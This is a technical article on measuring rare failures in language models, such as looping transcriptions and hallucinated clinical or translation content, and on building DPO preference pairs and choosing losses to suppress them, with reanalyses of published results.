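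Overall agreement with experts is a poor measure of a detector when failures are rare. If the failure rate is 1%, a detector that never flags anything agrees with the experts 99% of the time. Cohen's kappa, which discounts agreement expected by chance, gives this detector a score of zero. Matching totals can also mislead. The radiology search and its human readers usually counted the same number of references per report, but a miss and a false alarm in the same report would leave the total unchanged.

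The detector's error rates can also differ between the two models being compared. Fiedler measures a judge by s + c − 1, which is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for a useless one. On biology questions, the judge Gemma 4 31B scored 0.53 on answers from one model but 0.18 on answers from another. Correcting both models' results with one model's error rates could therefore lead to a confident but wrong conclusion about which model is better.

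Preference training can cause this problem because it changes the model's wording. A report generator that has learned to avoid "unchanged" might write that the heart "looks the way it did", which contains none of the 43 search strings. If a detector without false alarms caught 90% of failures before training and 45% afterwards, the measured suppression rate would be 50% even if the model failed just as often. Human readers should therefore check fresh answers from both models without knowing which model wrote each one.

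### Transcription models that loop

Cardoso and colleagues at the company Dharma-AI trained five open models to transcribe documents in Brazilian Portuguese. Two of them, olmOCR-2-7B and Nanonets-OCR2-3B, already specialised in transcription. The other three were general models that accept images. The models produced structured text with separate fields for the header, margin, footer and body.

A looping answer wastes computing time and delays other work on the same GPU. In the researchers' tests, requests that didn't loop took 15% to 71% longer on average while another request was looping. They estimated that replacing the loops with answers of normal length would have shortened the total running time by 4% to 42%, depending on the documents.

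After SFT, the researchers built preference pairs from 23,726 pages. Four of the fine-tuned models transcribed each page. Together with the reference transcription, this gave five candidates and ten possible pairs per page. A large model, Qwen3-VL-235B, scored every candidate from 0 to 1,000 on completeness, precision, formatting and structure. The researchers also tried a second judge but dropped it after people reviewed both judges' scores and reasons.

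They discarded a pair if both answers averaged below 800. A better answer that scored between 800 and 900 had to lead by at least 400 points, and one that scored 900 or more had to lead by at least 200. They kept looping outputs as rejected answers wherever possible. This left 49,170 of the 237,260 pairs.

Their detector flags an answer that reaches the 8,192-token output limit and contains repeated spans of text. It probably raises few false alarms, since a correct transcription would rarely meet both conditions, but it misses any loop that ends before the limit. The researchers don't give the repetition threshold or report how often the rule agrees with human readers.

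The test set for the models was 496 pages kept out of the training data. The quality score averages two measures of similarity to the reference transcription, one based on characters and the other on short word sequences. A perfect score is 1.

| Model | Looping: original | After SFT | After DPO | Quality: original | After SFT | After DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| olmOCR-2-7B | 1.41% | 1.01% | 0.40% | 0.823 | 0.928 | 0.927 |
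| Nanonets-OCR2-3B | 2.62% | 1.61% | 0.20% | 0.791 | 0.917 | 0.921 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 2.42% | 1.61% | 1.01% | 0.839 | 0.904 | 0.906 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 0.60% | 3.23% | 1.41% | 0.549 | 0.819 | 0.793 |
| Gemma-3-4b | 33.96% | 16.13% | 4.03% | 0.214 | 0.640 | 0.654 |

The looping rate fell after DPO in all five models. The paper reports an average suppression rate of 59.4%, but this average uses a looping rate of 0.60% for olmOCR after DPO, which conflicts with the 0.40% in the paper's main results. With 0.40%, the average would be 63%.

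### The model that got worse first

SFT made the 3-billion-parameter Qwen model loop more than five times as often. Dharma-AI's *Direct Preference Optimization Beyond Chatbots*, a follow-up post, suggests that the original model rarely looped because it wasn't really attempting the task, and that it wrote outputs long enough to get stuck only after SFT. The original model's quality score of 0.549 fits this explanation. The rise in average time per page from 1.5 to 1.9 seconds fits too, although extra loops alone would also have raised it. Comparing the lengths of the answers that didn't loop would be a better test, but neither the paper nor the post does so. The post first calls the result a single data point that can't prove a mechanism, but later calls it a confirmation.

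A low failure rate means little if the model does its task badly, so teams also need to score the model's performance on that task.

DPO then lowered this model's quality score from 0.819 to 0.793, although Dharma-AI claims that reducing loops did not lower quality. The drop on pages without loops may be larger. If looping pages score close to zero, having fewer of them should have raised the average, so the score on the remaining pages would have fallen from about 0.85 to 0.80. The paper gives no confidence intervals for these scores, so some of the drop could be chance.

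### Turning the percentages back into pages

One page is 0.2% of a 496-page test, so the published rates can be converted into page counts. The intervals below treat the tests before and after DPO as independent, while the p-values account for the fact that both versions were tested on the same pages. Each p-value is a range because the paper doesn't report how many pages caused loops in both versions.

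| Model | Looping pages after SFT | After DPO | Suppression rate | 95% interval | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| olmOCR-2-7B | 5 | 2 | 60% | Below 0% to 96% | 0.25–0.45 |
| Nanonets-OCR2-3B | 8 | 1 | 88% | 7% to 99.7% | 0.016–0.039 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 8 | 5 | 38% | Below 0% to 84% | 0.25–0.58 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 16 | 7 | 56% | Below 0% to 85% | 0.004–0.09 |
| Gemma-3-4b | 80 | 20 | 75% | 59% to 85% | Below 0.001 |

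The headline reduction of 87.6%, for the Nanonets model, is a drop from 8 failures to 1. This is decent evidence of some improvement, but the counts are too small to estimate the true suppression rate with any precision. It is also the best of five results, and if DPO had no effect on any model, the best result would still look this good roughly 8% to 18% of the time.

The falls from 5 to 2 and from 8 to 5 are very weak evidence by themselves. For the smaller Qwen model, the earlier rise from 3 looping pages to 16 (p ≤ 0.004) is better established than the later fall to 7. Only Gemma's result is large enough to support a useful estimate of the effect, and Gemma still loops on 4% of pages.

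The results are more convincing when combined. The four models other than Gemma went from 37 looping pages to 15, which would happen by chance about 0.3% of the time if every failure were independent. The failures aren't fully independent, since one awkward page may make several models loop. This training probably reduces looping in general, but how much it helps any one of the four is still unclear.

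The benchmark may also slightly overstate how well the chosen models perform. Cardoso and colleagues write that it played no part in model selection, but elsewhere they describe choosing the DPO settings partly by benchmark performance, which favours settings that scored well by chance.

A count also applies only to the version of the model that produced it. The researchers compressed the Nanonets model after DPO by storing its numbers with fewer bits. One format left it with a single looping page, another raised the count to 9, and the most aggressive format raised it to 55, far more than before DPO.

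### Did rejecting the loops make the difference?

The judge also preferred complete and accurate transcriptions, so the pairs taught more than how to avoid loops. Cardoso and colleagues don't say how many rejected answers looped. If each of the four models looped on 1% to 3% of the 23,726 pages, together they produced about 950 to 2,850 loops. Each loop could be the rejected answer in at most four pairs, so loops would appear in no more than about 8% to 23% of the final dataset, and most of the pairs probably concerned ordinary transcription quality.

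One could separate the two effects by training one copy of a model only on pairs that include a looping answer and another copy on the same number of pairs that don't. If both copies looped less, general quality training would account for some of the improvement. Nobody seems to have published this test for transcription.

The closest example is Liquid AI's work on looping in reasoning models. Its preference pairs cover only the token that starts a loop. That token is rejected, and up to 20 plausible alternatives from the same model are preferred. Training on these pairs cut looping from 10.2% to 1.4% in an early version of the company's 2.6-billion-parameter model, and from 22.9% to 1% in Qwen3.5-4B. These are the company's own figures, and its post doesn't give the number of test answers.

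Rejecting loops can therefore work without any pairs about general quality. The quality pairs may still have contributed in Dharma-AI's experiment, which used a different loss and task. Liquid AI's models also scored higher on mathematics and coding after the training, which the company attributes entirely to the reduction in looping. Removing the failure may therefore raise a model's quality score even when the pairs teach it nothing else.

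Other developers build pairs around repetition alone. *Jais 3* (2026), a report on a family of Arabic-centred models, uses the single-token method as a short stage after SFT. *Solving LLM Repetition Problem in Production* (2025) pairs correct answers with versions containing 2, 4, 8 or 16 repetitions. Pairs like these would suit the missing experiment because the two answers differ in little except the loop.

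### How many answers to test

A test with no failures doesn't show that the failure rate is zero. If the true rate is r, the chance of seeing no failures in N independent answers is $(1-r)^N$. The largest rate still compatible with a clean test, at 95% confidence, is the one that makes this chance 5%:

$$(1-r)^N = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad r \approx \frac{-\ln 0.05}{N} \approx \frac{3}{N}$$

Even zero failures on 496 pages would be compatible with a true rate as high as 3/496, or 0.6%. The Nanonets model failed once, which raises the numerator to about 4.7, so its measured rate of 0.2% is compatible with a true rate of nearly 1%.

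By this rule, a team needs 300 answers with no failures to claim a rate below 1%, and 3,000 to claim one below 0.1%. But a model that meets the 0.1% target can still fail the test. If its true rate is 0.05%, half the target, it has only a 22% chance of producing 3,000 answers without a failure. At 0.01%, the chance is 74%.

Measuring an improvement usually takes more answers than ruling out a high rate. The table shows roughly how many answers are needed for a failure that starts at 1% or 0.1%. The sample sizes in the last two rows give an 80% chance of detecting the drop at the 5% significance level, assuming the two sets of answers are independent.

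| Aim | Starting rate 1% | Starting rate 0.1% |
|---|---|---|
| See at least one failure, with 95% probability | 300 | 3,000 |
| Measure the rate to within half its value | 1,500 | 15,000 |
| Detect a 90% suppression rate | 1,100 per model | 11,000 per model |
| Detect a 50% suppression rate | 4,700 per model | 47,000 per model |

Even the larger tests are practical for looping. The loop detector needs only the model's output, not the reference transcription of every page that the quality score requires, so the team can use any pages typical of the job. At the speed measured for the Nanonets model after DPO, 11,000 pages would take about five hours on one GPU. Reading 11,000 radiology reports at one minute each would take a person 183 hours, so a team without a good automatic detector may have to settle for a less precise estimate.

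Testing on inputs that often cause the failure requires fewer test inputs. If the failure rate on difficult pages is 10%, about 100 pages per model are enough to detect a 90% drop. The result applies to those pages rather than to ordinary use, so the team still needs to test on typical inputs before release.

The team also has to rerun the starting model on the difficult pages. When a model samples its answers at random, some of its failures are bad luck, and it will get those pages right on a second attempt without any training. Comparing the new model with the old failures would count that luck as an improvement. Ten attempts at one page are also not ten independent trials, because a page that causes one loop is likely to cause another.

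## Building the preference pairs

A team that has counted how often the failure occurs has a detector and a collection of faulty answers. It can use both to build preference pairs, as long as it keeps the test inputs out of training. DPO trains the model on every difference between the two answers in a pair, so most of the work is controlling how they differ.

### Four ways to make a pair

The most precise method is to edit the fault out of a real answer. This gives a minimal-edit pair, in which the two answers differ only where the failure occurs. GPT-4's line edits to the radiology reports were an attempt at this, but GPT-4 had to delete some lines because it didn't have the images.

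A model can also criticise and revise its own answer. This takes little work, but the model may miss the fault or rewrite sentences that were fine. In *Hallucination Detection-Guided Preference Optimization for Clinical Summarization* (Seethakantha, Thai and colleagues, 2026), Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct revised its own summaries of hospital notes. Clinicians found 29 false or unsupported statements in the original summaries and 31 in the revised ones. When a detector first marked the suspicious passages, the revised summaries contained 25 or 22, depending on the detector.

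Another method is to sample several answers to the same prompt and let the detector sort them into faulty and clean. Both answers are then in the model's own style, though they may differ in many ways besides the fault. The method also needs prompts on which the model sometimes fails and sometimes succeeds. If it fails with probability q and writes k independent answers, the chance of getting at least one of each kind is

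$$1 - q^k - (1-q)^k$$

With eight answers, this is 99% for a failure rate of 50% but only 8% for a failure rate of 1%.

When a fault is rare, corrupting a good answer may be easier than finding a real example. Sun, Min and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Low-Level Visual Hallucinations Requires Self-Awareness*, masked parts of correct answers about image quality and had a model fill the gaps without seeing the image. They used the filled-in answers, which contain the model's guesses, as the rejected ones. They also made a version with "I don't know" in the gaps and ranked it between the correct answer and the guess. A radiology team could similarly mask "mildly enlarged" and see whether the model writes "unchanged". Inventing faults by hand is riskier, because the model may never make them.

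### One pair by hand

Suppose a model writes summaries for patients leaving hospital, and its target failure is naming a test that the notes don't record. The notes in this invented example mention pneumonia, a chest X-ray, antibiotics and a temporary kidney problem. The model writes:

"You were admitted with pneumonia. A chest CT showed an infection in your right lung. We gave you antibiotics through a vein and then by mouth. Your kidneys were under strain when you arrived but recovered."

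The notes record no CT, so this is a failure. The next step is to find the smallest stretch of text that has to change. Seethakantha and colleagues gave one of their detectors annotation guidelines that define this as the minimal span whose replacement makes the statement correct and grammatical. Here the span is "CT", and the replacement, taken from the notes, is "X-ray". If the notes had recorded no imaging, the editor would have to remove the claim that a scan showed the infection.

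The team then runs the detector on both versions, compares them word by word and has someone who knows the field read them. It stores the pair with the prompt exactly as the model receives it in use, including the notes. Together AI, for example, takes each pair as one line containing the conversation so far, a preferred message and a rejected message. On long-context jobs that train low-rank adapters, each side gets half the context length, so a 32,000-token model has room for 16,000 tokens per side. A long hospital record could exceed that limit.

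The table shows the finished pair's preferred answer, followed by three careless alternatives. The rejected answer is the original summary each time.

| Preferred answer | What else changed | What the pair also rewards |
|---|---|---|
| The original with "CT" changed to "X-ray" | Nothing | Nothing obvious |
| "You were admitted with pneumonia and treated with antibiotics." | The scan result and the kidney problem are gone | Shorter answers and omitted findings |
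| The corrected summary, opening with "We know this was a frightening time" | The tone is warmer | Sympathy, whether or not the facts are right |
| The original with "A chest CT" changed to "Imaging" | The test has no name | Vagueness, even about tests that the notes record |

The second row could do considerable damage. The original has about 40 tokens that the short version lacks. If training lowers the log-probability of each by just 0.1, the gap in log-probability between the two answers grows by 4 and the loss falls, even though "CT" is barely less likely than before.

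Some deletions are unavoidable, so it's worth comparing the average lengths of the preferred and rejected answers across the dataset. Minimal edits avoid most of these problems, though standard DPO can work badly when the two answers are nearly identical.

*Balancing Knowledge Delivery and Emotional Comfort in Healthcare Conversational Systems* (Tsai and Chen, 2025) uses pairs that deliberately differ in tone. The preferred answers are soothing rewrites of doctors' replies, and the rejected answers are the originals. DPO raised a small model's average emotional score from 0.54 to 0.67, compared with 0.64 for SFT. However, the DPO model's answers shared less wording with the doctors' replies, scoring 23.8 against 27.3 for SFT. Shared wording is a poor measure of medical accuracy, so this doesn't prove that the model lost knowledge. But a team that wants only to correct facts could accidentally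 change its model's tone if its preferred and rejected answers also differ in tone.

### The Pink Elephant study

*Suppressing Pink Elephants with Direct Principle Feedback* (Castricato, Lile and colleagues, 2024) describes an early example of pairs made by revision. The aim was to make a chatbot avoid any subject its instructions prohibited (the "Pink Elephant") and discuss a related one instead. For instance, a chatbot for British universities might have to avoid discussing American universities.

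The dataset contains 162,000 synthetic conversations. GPT-4 generated 200 everyday topics and then about 2,500 pairs of contrasting subjects, such as Nike and Adidas. The researchers checked both lists by hand. StableBeluga2-70B, an open model, planned conversations that drifted from the permitted subject to the forbidden one, and then wrote them out. Without the planning step, the conversations weren't fluent or realistic enough.

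The same model then criticised the chatbot's last reply and rewrote it without the forbidden subject. The original reply became the rejected answer, and the rewrite became the preferred one. The researchers had to hide the conversation plan during this step because the model tended to leave the forbidden subject in when it could see the plan.

To clean the data, they cut each conversation at the chatbot's first mention of the forbidden subject. They then removed conversations with any of these defects:

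- The chatbot mentioned the subject before its last reply.
- The original last reply didn't mention it.
- The rewritten reply still did.

Exact matching would miss variants of a name, so the matching used two measures of spelling difference and a measure of similarity in meaning, with a cut-off of 0.8. The training, validation and test sets shared no subject pairs, so a model couldn't pass the test by memorising which subjects to avoid.

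The researchers trained two OpenHermes models, with 7 and 13 billion parameters, using DPO alone. They set β fairly high, at 0.5, to keep the models' other behaviour close to the original. GPT-4 judged whether each reply mentioned the forbidden subject. On 200 replies, it agreed with two of the researchers 98.5% and 94.5% of the time, about as often as the two agreed with each other (95.5%).

| Model | Mentions the subject without the instruction | Mentions it despite the instruction |
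|---|---|---|
| OpenHermes-13B | 34% | 34% |
| OpenHermes-13B after DPO | 34% | 15% |
| OpenHermes-7B | 33% | 36% |
| OpenHermes-7B after DPO | 34% | 17% |
| Llama-2-13B-Chat | 33% | 25% |
| GPT-4 | 33% | 13% |

The instruction had no effect on the original 13-billion-parameter model. After training, the same instruction reduced the rate from 34% to 15%, a suppression rate of 56%. The rates would probably be lower in ordinary use, because these conversations steer towards the forbidden subject and in some the user asks about it directly.

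The figure without the instruction stayed at 34%, which is just as important. The model had learned to avoid subjects when instructed to, and it still discussed them freely otherwise. This is probably because the forbidden subject varied between conversations, while the instruction was always present. Pairs that target a single fault don't automatically provide this protection, because they all reject the same behaviour.

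The dataset took about 2,000 hours on A100 GPUs, plus 20,000 to 30,000 hours for prototypes. A team targeting one specific fault should need far less, since it doesn't have to cover thousands of subjects.

### A translator's own mistakes

In the Pink Elephant study, another model wrote both answers. In *Mitigating Hallucinated Translations in Large Language Models with Hallucination-focused Preference Optimization*, Tang, Chatterjee and Garg (2025) instead collected the mistakes of the model they wanted to fix. That model, ALMA-7B-R, is a specialised translation model that occasionally repeats itself endlessly or produces text that has little to do with the source sentence.

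The researchers had it translate 2 to 10 million English news sentences into each of five languages. A detector rated how closely each translation matched its source in meaning, on a scale from 1 to 5. They converted this into a hallucination score:

$$\text{HS} = 1 - \frac{\text{rating}}{5}$$

Any translation scoring at least 0.5 became a rejected answer. For the preferred answer, the researchers sampled 40 new translations of the same sentence from the same model and kept the one closest in meaning to the source, provided it scored below 0.5. This nearly always worked and produced 16,612 pairs in total, ranging from 671 for German to 8,349 for Chinese.

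Training on these pairs cut the average hallucination rate from 0.127% to 0.005%, a 96% reduction. The test covered about 473,000 sentences per language, and total hallucinations fell from 2,994 to 120, so chance can't explain the drop. A model trained on these pairs and some general translation pairs hallucinated 89% less in three languages without any training pairs.

The same detector selected the pairs and measured the result, so the measured improvement may be too high. With a cut-off of 0.4, which also counts less extreme errors, the model trained on both kinds of pairs had a suppression rate of 75%. A separate check for repeated phrases also found an improvement.

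The rejected translations averaged 844 characters and the preferred ones 168, mainly because many of the hallucinations were loops of repeated text. The source sentences averaged 157 characters, so the excess length is part of the failure being removed. The same difference would be a warning sign in a dataset meant to correct wrong names or dates.

Tang and colleagues used a loss that combines a preference term with SFT on the preferred translations. On the development set, SFT alone reduced the hallucination rate only to 0.078%. The preference term alone raised it to 3.6%, almost entirely because the Russian translations went wrong.

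### Unsupported statements in clinical summaries

Seethakantha and colleagues also made preference pairs from their detector-guided revisions, with the revision as the preferred answer and the model's first draft as the rejected one. DPO on these pairs reduced the number of false or unsupported statements clinicians found from 29 to 15. The count fell from 26 to 13 for a smaller Llama model, but only from 15 to 13 for Gemma-3-4B.

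The improvement in the main model came entirely from a drop in unsupported statements, from 21 to 7. Statements that contradicted the notes stayed at 8, even though revising with the same detector had cut them to 1. With counts this small, it's hard to tell whether the model really failed to learn that part of the correction.

The revision prompt also told the model to add missing important information, so the pairs rewarded completeness as well as accuracy. That makes sense for improving summaries, but a team that wants to remove only one fault should leave such instructions out.

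Liu, Ni and colleagues (2026), in *Coverage-Controlled Preference Mining from Noisy Claim Verification for Evidence-Grounded Generation*, used sampling and sorting for a similar task. They had Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct write eight summaries for each of 2,160 prompts, drawn from 72 patients' records. A second model compared every claim with the record and labelled it supported, contradicted or not addressed. Each summary then received the score

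$$U = n_A - 3n_B - 0.5n_C + 0.25\min(n, 12) - 2dn - 2m$$

where $n_A$, $n_B$ and $n_C$ count the claims with those three labels, n is their total, d is the share of repeated text and m counts template-like phrases. The reward for more claims stops at 12.

The preferred summary had to score at least 2 points more than the rejected one, and their claim counts could differ by at most six. The preferred summary could have at most two claims labelled as contradicted, while the rejected one needed at least one that the checking model had flagged by a wide margin. This left 1,513 pairs.

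After DPO, the rate of contradicted claims, as measured by the checking model, fell from 10.7% to 1.9%, a suppression rate of 82%. When GPT-4o, which was not used to build the pairs, checked the claims instead, the rate fell from 11.6% to 6.4%, or 45%. Two researchers also compared summaries without knowing which model had written them. They judged the trained model's summary more faithful 56 times and the original model's 18 times.

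The effect was much smaller on 1,000 patients from a later version of the hospital database, where GPT-4o's rate fell from 11.2% to 10.2%, a relative drop of 9%. The improvement seems to depend heavily on how closely new records and prompts resemble those used for training.

Liu and colleagues also built pairs without the rules that keep the two summaries similar in content. In these pairs, the preferred summaries had on average 1.6 fewer claims than the rejected ones. A model trained on them repeated itself about five times as much as one trained on the matched pairs, made fewer supported claims and had a higher error rate according to GPT-4o. The unmatched pairs had the larger apparent difference in accuracy, so someone judging by the detector alone would have chosen them.

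### The model's own answers and borrowed ones

An on-policy answer is sampled from the model being trained, while a borrowed answer comes from a person or another model. The argument for on-policy rejected answers is that training makes the mistakes in the pairs less likely, and borrowed answers may not contain the mistakes that the model makes.

Suppose a report generator writes "unchanged" with probability 0.50 and "stable" with probability 0.10, where either word would make a false comparison. The rejected reports come from another model that prefers "stable". If training lowers "stable" to 0.02 and the other words gain in proportion, "unchanged" rises to 0.54. *Optimizing LVLMs with On-Policy Data for Effective Hallucination Mitigation* (2025), which concerns models that read images, describes the more general problem that a model's dominant hallucination can remain dominant after training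 on answers it did not generate.

Preferred answers borrowed from another source may have almost no probability under the reference model. *Mitigating Hallucinations in Large Vision-Language Models via DPO* (2025) argues that DPO can't teach such answers, since the loss measures only the change from the reference model. Suppose the model's own report, which is rejected, has a log-probability of −40 and an expert's preferred report has −200. If training raises the expert's report to −170 and leaves the rejected one unchanged, the expert's report has gained 30 relative to the rejected one. With β at 0.1, that gain reduces the pair's weight in the gradient from 0.5 to 0.05, but the model is still extremely unlikely to write the expert's report.

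*P$^2$-DPO* (2026) goes further and calls it mathematically impossible to learn answers that the reference model would never generate. That is true if the reference model gives an answer a probability of exactly zero, but language models don't normally do this. Training on an improbable answer can also make some of its individual phrases more likely. The practical objection that pairs with improbable answers are inefficient still seems sound.

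Answers the model didn't write can still work. Castricato and colleagues used them and more than halved the failure rate, though they didn't test whether OpenHermes's own answers would have done better. In Banerjee and colleagues' work, radiologists wrote the rejected reports, but the model had learned similar phrasing from training on such reports. *P$^2$-DPO* counts an answer as on-policy if the reference model gives it a non-trivial probability, whoever wrote it. A team can check this by comparing the answer's average log-probability per token under the reference model with that of the model's own answers.

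On-policy answers aren't enough by themselves. When Liu and colleagues paired their model's summaries at random, the checking model's error rate was 10.3% after training, almost the same as before.

A sensible default is to use the model's real failures as the rejected answers and the same answers, corrected with as few changes as possible, as the chosen ones. If the model still gives the corrections low probability, the recipe in *Mitigating Hallucinations in Large Vision-Language Models via DPO* is to run SFT on them first and start DPO from the resulting model.

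### Pairs that keep legitimate behaviour

If no preferred summary mentions a CT scan, the model may stop mentioning scans that did take place. The dataset therefore also needs pairs in which the preferred answer correctly uses the wording that the other pairs discourage. For a patient who had a CT, the preferred summary would say so, and the rejected one would omit it or call it an X-ray. For a report generator, some prompts should include an earlier exam, and the preferred report should correctly compare the new exam with it.

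*BITS Pilani at SemEval-2026 Task 9* (2026) shows how training can reduce one type of error while increasing another. After SFT, a model for detecting polarising text missed 158 cases and raised 137 false alarms. DPO with 721 pairs cut the misses to 64 but doubled the false alarms to 274. The researchers attribute this to noisy pairs, though the same result would appear if most of the pairs corrected misses. In a later dataset, 62% of the pairs addressed false alarms and 38% addressed misses.

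Nobody seems to have established the right share of keep-the-behaviour pairs. A reasonable start is to include them for every situation where the words can be correct, then adjust the share if a test shows too many omissions. Pairs about general translation quality can also help. Tang and colleagues' training lowered a translation-quality score from 81.8 to 80.8, and adding such pairs brought it back to 81.6 and left the hallucination rate at 0.005%.

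### Expert annotators, model annotators and wrong labels

Experts who write preferred answers should work from exactly the same input as the model, because they often know things that the input doesn't include. When Seethakantha and colleagues ran SFT on summaries written by clinicians, the number of false or unsupported statements rose from 29 to 57. Clinicians draw on more than the notes in the prompt when they write such summaries, so training on their summaries may teach a model to add details without a source.

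Experts also disagree with each other. The two researchers who compared Liu and colleagues' summaries gave the same verdict only 58% to 64% of the time, depending on the question. Agreement should be higher on a narrow fault with a written definition. Experts' time is probably best spent writing that definition, settling boundary cases and checking a sample of the pairs, while models do most of the labelling. In Tang and colleagues' work, native speakers found severe errors in 97% of the flagged Chinese translations and 87% of the flagged German ones.

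A few wrong labels need not ruin the training. Suppose a share ε of the pairs have their answers the wrong way round, and the model can't tell which ones. If z is β times the gap between the answers, the average loss is

$$-(1-\varepsilon)\log\sigma(z) - \varepsilon\log\sigma(-z)$$

If a fraction ε of the labels are wrong, the expected loss is lowest when σ(z) = 1 − ε, or z = log((1 − ε)/ε), where z is β times the gap. With no wrong labels, a larger gap always lowers the loss. At β = 0.1, the best gap is 22 with 10% wrong and 8.5 with 30% wrong. At the start of training, 10% wrong labels reduce the average push in the right direction by 20%, and 30% reduce it by 60%. If half are wrong, the average push is zero and the model learns nothing about the fault.

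Liu and colleagues' checking model was unreliable on individual claims. Only about 29% of its wide-margin flags were correct, and they caught about 18% of the contradicted claims. The pairs were still useful because each one compared whole summaries, which let errors on individual claims average out. The preferred answers had an average of 0.5 flagged claims and the rejected ones had 4.8. A fault that occurs once per answer needs a more accurate detector because there is only one instance to judge.

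Mislabelled examples hurt Tang and colleagues' model. When they lowered the cut-off for rejected translations from 0.5 to 0.45, they got more pairs, but some of the added translations weren't true hallucinations. After training on the larger dataset, the model still produced 433 hallucinations across the five development sets, compared with 120 after training on the smaller one.

### How many pairs to build

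Adding pairs has often brought little benefit. In *Reverse Preference Optimization for Complex Instruction Following* (2025), DPO scored 80.6 with 5,000 pairs, 80.9 with 15,000 and 80.3 with 20,000 on one measure of instruction following. For the detector of polarising text, 330 filtered pairs reduced total errors from 295 to 287, while the full 721 raised them to 338. The filtering removed duplicates and pairs with mismatched lengths, so the smaller dataset was also cleaner.

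Variety in the prompts may matter more than the number of pairs. *An Empirical Study of SFT-DPO Interaction and Parameterization in Small Language Models* (2026) tested this on sonnets. Training on 65 pairs gave slightly better results than SFT, but training on 325 pairs made from only 65 prompts gave no improvement. The differences are tiny, and a small model writing poetry is very different from a clinical system. Still, five corrections of the same X-ray report are probably less useful than corrections of five different reports.

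None of these experiments varied the number of pairs for a single named fault in a domain-specific model. Liu and colleagues' 1,513 pairs and Tang and colleagues' 16,612 produced large drops, but neither group looked for the minimum. A team can look for it by training on a quarter, half and all of its pairs and measuring the failure rate each time. If going from half to all of the pairs changes the rate little, more of the same pairs probably won't help.

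When a failure is rare, finding the faulty answers may be most of the work. At a failure rate of 1%, collecting 1,000 natural failures takes about 100,000 answers. Tang and colleagues found only 673 hallucinations in about 9.5 million German translations. Using inputs that often cause the failure, or deliberately corrupting answers, can shorten the search considerably.

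## Choosing a loss that leaves the rest of the answer alone

The two answers in a minimal-edit pair differ in only a few words, but the DPO loss sums the log-probabilities of every word in both. How much training disturbs the shared words depends on where the edit falls and on any terms the team adds to the loss.

### Which tokens the loss acts on

Take the hospital summary in which the rejected answer names a chest CT and the preferred answer names an X-ray. *Masking Frequent Tokens Sharpens Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) writes the quantity inside the DPO loss as a sum over tokens:

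$$m = \beta\Big[\sum_{t=1}^{T_w} a_t^w - \sum_{t=1}^{T_l} a_t^l\Big], \qquad a_t = \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

Here $a_t$ is the change in one token's log-probability since training began, and β multiplies every token's change equally. After some training, the changes might look like this (the figures are invented):

| Part of the summary | Change in preferred answer | Change in rejected answer | Contribution to the gap |
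|---|---|---|---|
| "You were admitted with pneumonia. A chest" | −0.2 | −0.2 | 0 |
| "X-ray" or "CT" | +0.9 | −2.0 | 2.9 |
| "showed an infection in your right lung." | −0.1 | −0.4 | 0.3 |
| The last two sentences | −0.1 | −0.2 | 0.1 |
| Whole answer | +0.5 | −2.8 | 3.3 |

The shared opening has the same context in both answers, so its terms cancel exactly in both the loss and the gradient. *TAB-PO* (2026), which deals with structured output such as JSON, points out a drawback of this: when the model gives a correct shared token a low probability, DPO does not directly raise it.

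The words after the edit are the same in both answers, but their contexts differ. "Showed" follows "X-ray" in one answer and "CT" in the other, so the loss raises its probability in the first context and lowers it in the second. Because the same weights produce both probabilities and the contexts are very similar, the two changes largely offset each other. In the table, the edit accounts for 2.9 of the total gap of 3.3.

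The standard loss does not penalize a model for the tokens in a rejected report that come before the first edit. Banerjee and colleagues warned that it would "harshly penalize" the model for every token in the report, including the correct lines. That exaggerates the penalty for later lines that both reports contain, but it is closer to the truth for correct lines with no counterpart in the preferred report. Their results fit this reading, since leaving the unedited lines out of the loss changed little.

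The probabilities of the shared words can still change despite the cancellation, because every token's probability depends on the same weights. Lowering the probability of "CT" can therefore also alter the opening.

### The gap can grow while both answers become less likely

In the earlier radiology example, the preferred report's log-probability rose by 1, the rejected one's fell by 3, and the loss was 0.513. If the preferred report's log-probability had instead fallen by 2 and the rejected one's by 6, the gap between the two changes would still be 4 and the loss would be the same, but the preferred report would be only about a seventh as likely as it was before training.

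Any one long answer is so improbable that losing it hardly matters in itself. What matters is which answers become more likely instead. Suppose that after "A chest", the hospital model's probabilities change like this:

| Next word | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| CT | 0.60 | 0.02 |
| X-ray | 0.30 | 0.20 |
| MRI | 0.05 | 0.70 |
| Anything else | 0.05 | 0.08 |

The loss has fallen from 0.693 to 0.554 because "X-ray" went from half as likely as "CT" to ten times as likely. A detector that searches only for "CT" would report a suppression rate of 97%. But the notes record neither a CT nor an MRI, so naming either is an error, and the chance of that error has risen from 65% to 72% because "MRI" has become more likely.

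### Likelihood displacement

*Unintentional Unalignment* (Razin, Malladi and colleagues, 2024) uses the term "likelihood displacement" for cases where training reduces the loss but the average log-probability of the preferred answers falls. The paper calls the displacement benign if the answers that become more likely are as good as the preferred one, and catastrophic if those answers are much worse.

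DPO can lower the probability of the answer it is meant to favor. The researchers first produced this effect in a very simple setting, where a model read a statement and replied with one token saying whether it agreed. After a round of SFT, they ran DPO on a single prompt. Training OLMo-1B to prefer "No" to "Never" cut the probability of "No" from 0.85 to as low as 0.01, and "Yes" was among the tokens that gained most. Training Llama-3-8B to prefer "Yes" to "No" cut the probability of "Yes" from 0.99 to 0.03, but this was mostly harmless because the probability went to variants such as lowercase "yes".

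This happens because of how a model scores its next token. The model summarises the text so far as a list of numbers, called the hidden embedding, and has another list, called the unembedding, for each token in its vocabulary. A token's score, or logit, is the inner product of the two lists, and the softmax function turns the logits into probabilities. When both answers are a single token, a DPO step moves the hidden embedding in the direction of the preferred token's unembedding minus the rejected token's. This also raises the logit of every other token whose unembedding points in roughly that direction.

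A toy version with one number per token shows how "Yes" can gain the most probability. The number measures disagreement, with "Yes" at −2, "No" at 2 and "Never" at 3. The step's direction is the number for "No" minus the number for "Never", or 2 − 3 = −1, so a step of size 1 raises the logit of "Yes" by 2 and lowers those of "No" by 2 and "Never" by 3.

| Token | Change in logit | Probability before | Probability after |
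|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | +2 | 0.05 | 0.75 |
| No | −2 | 0.85 | 0.24 |
| Never | −3 | 0.10 | 0.01 |

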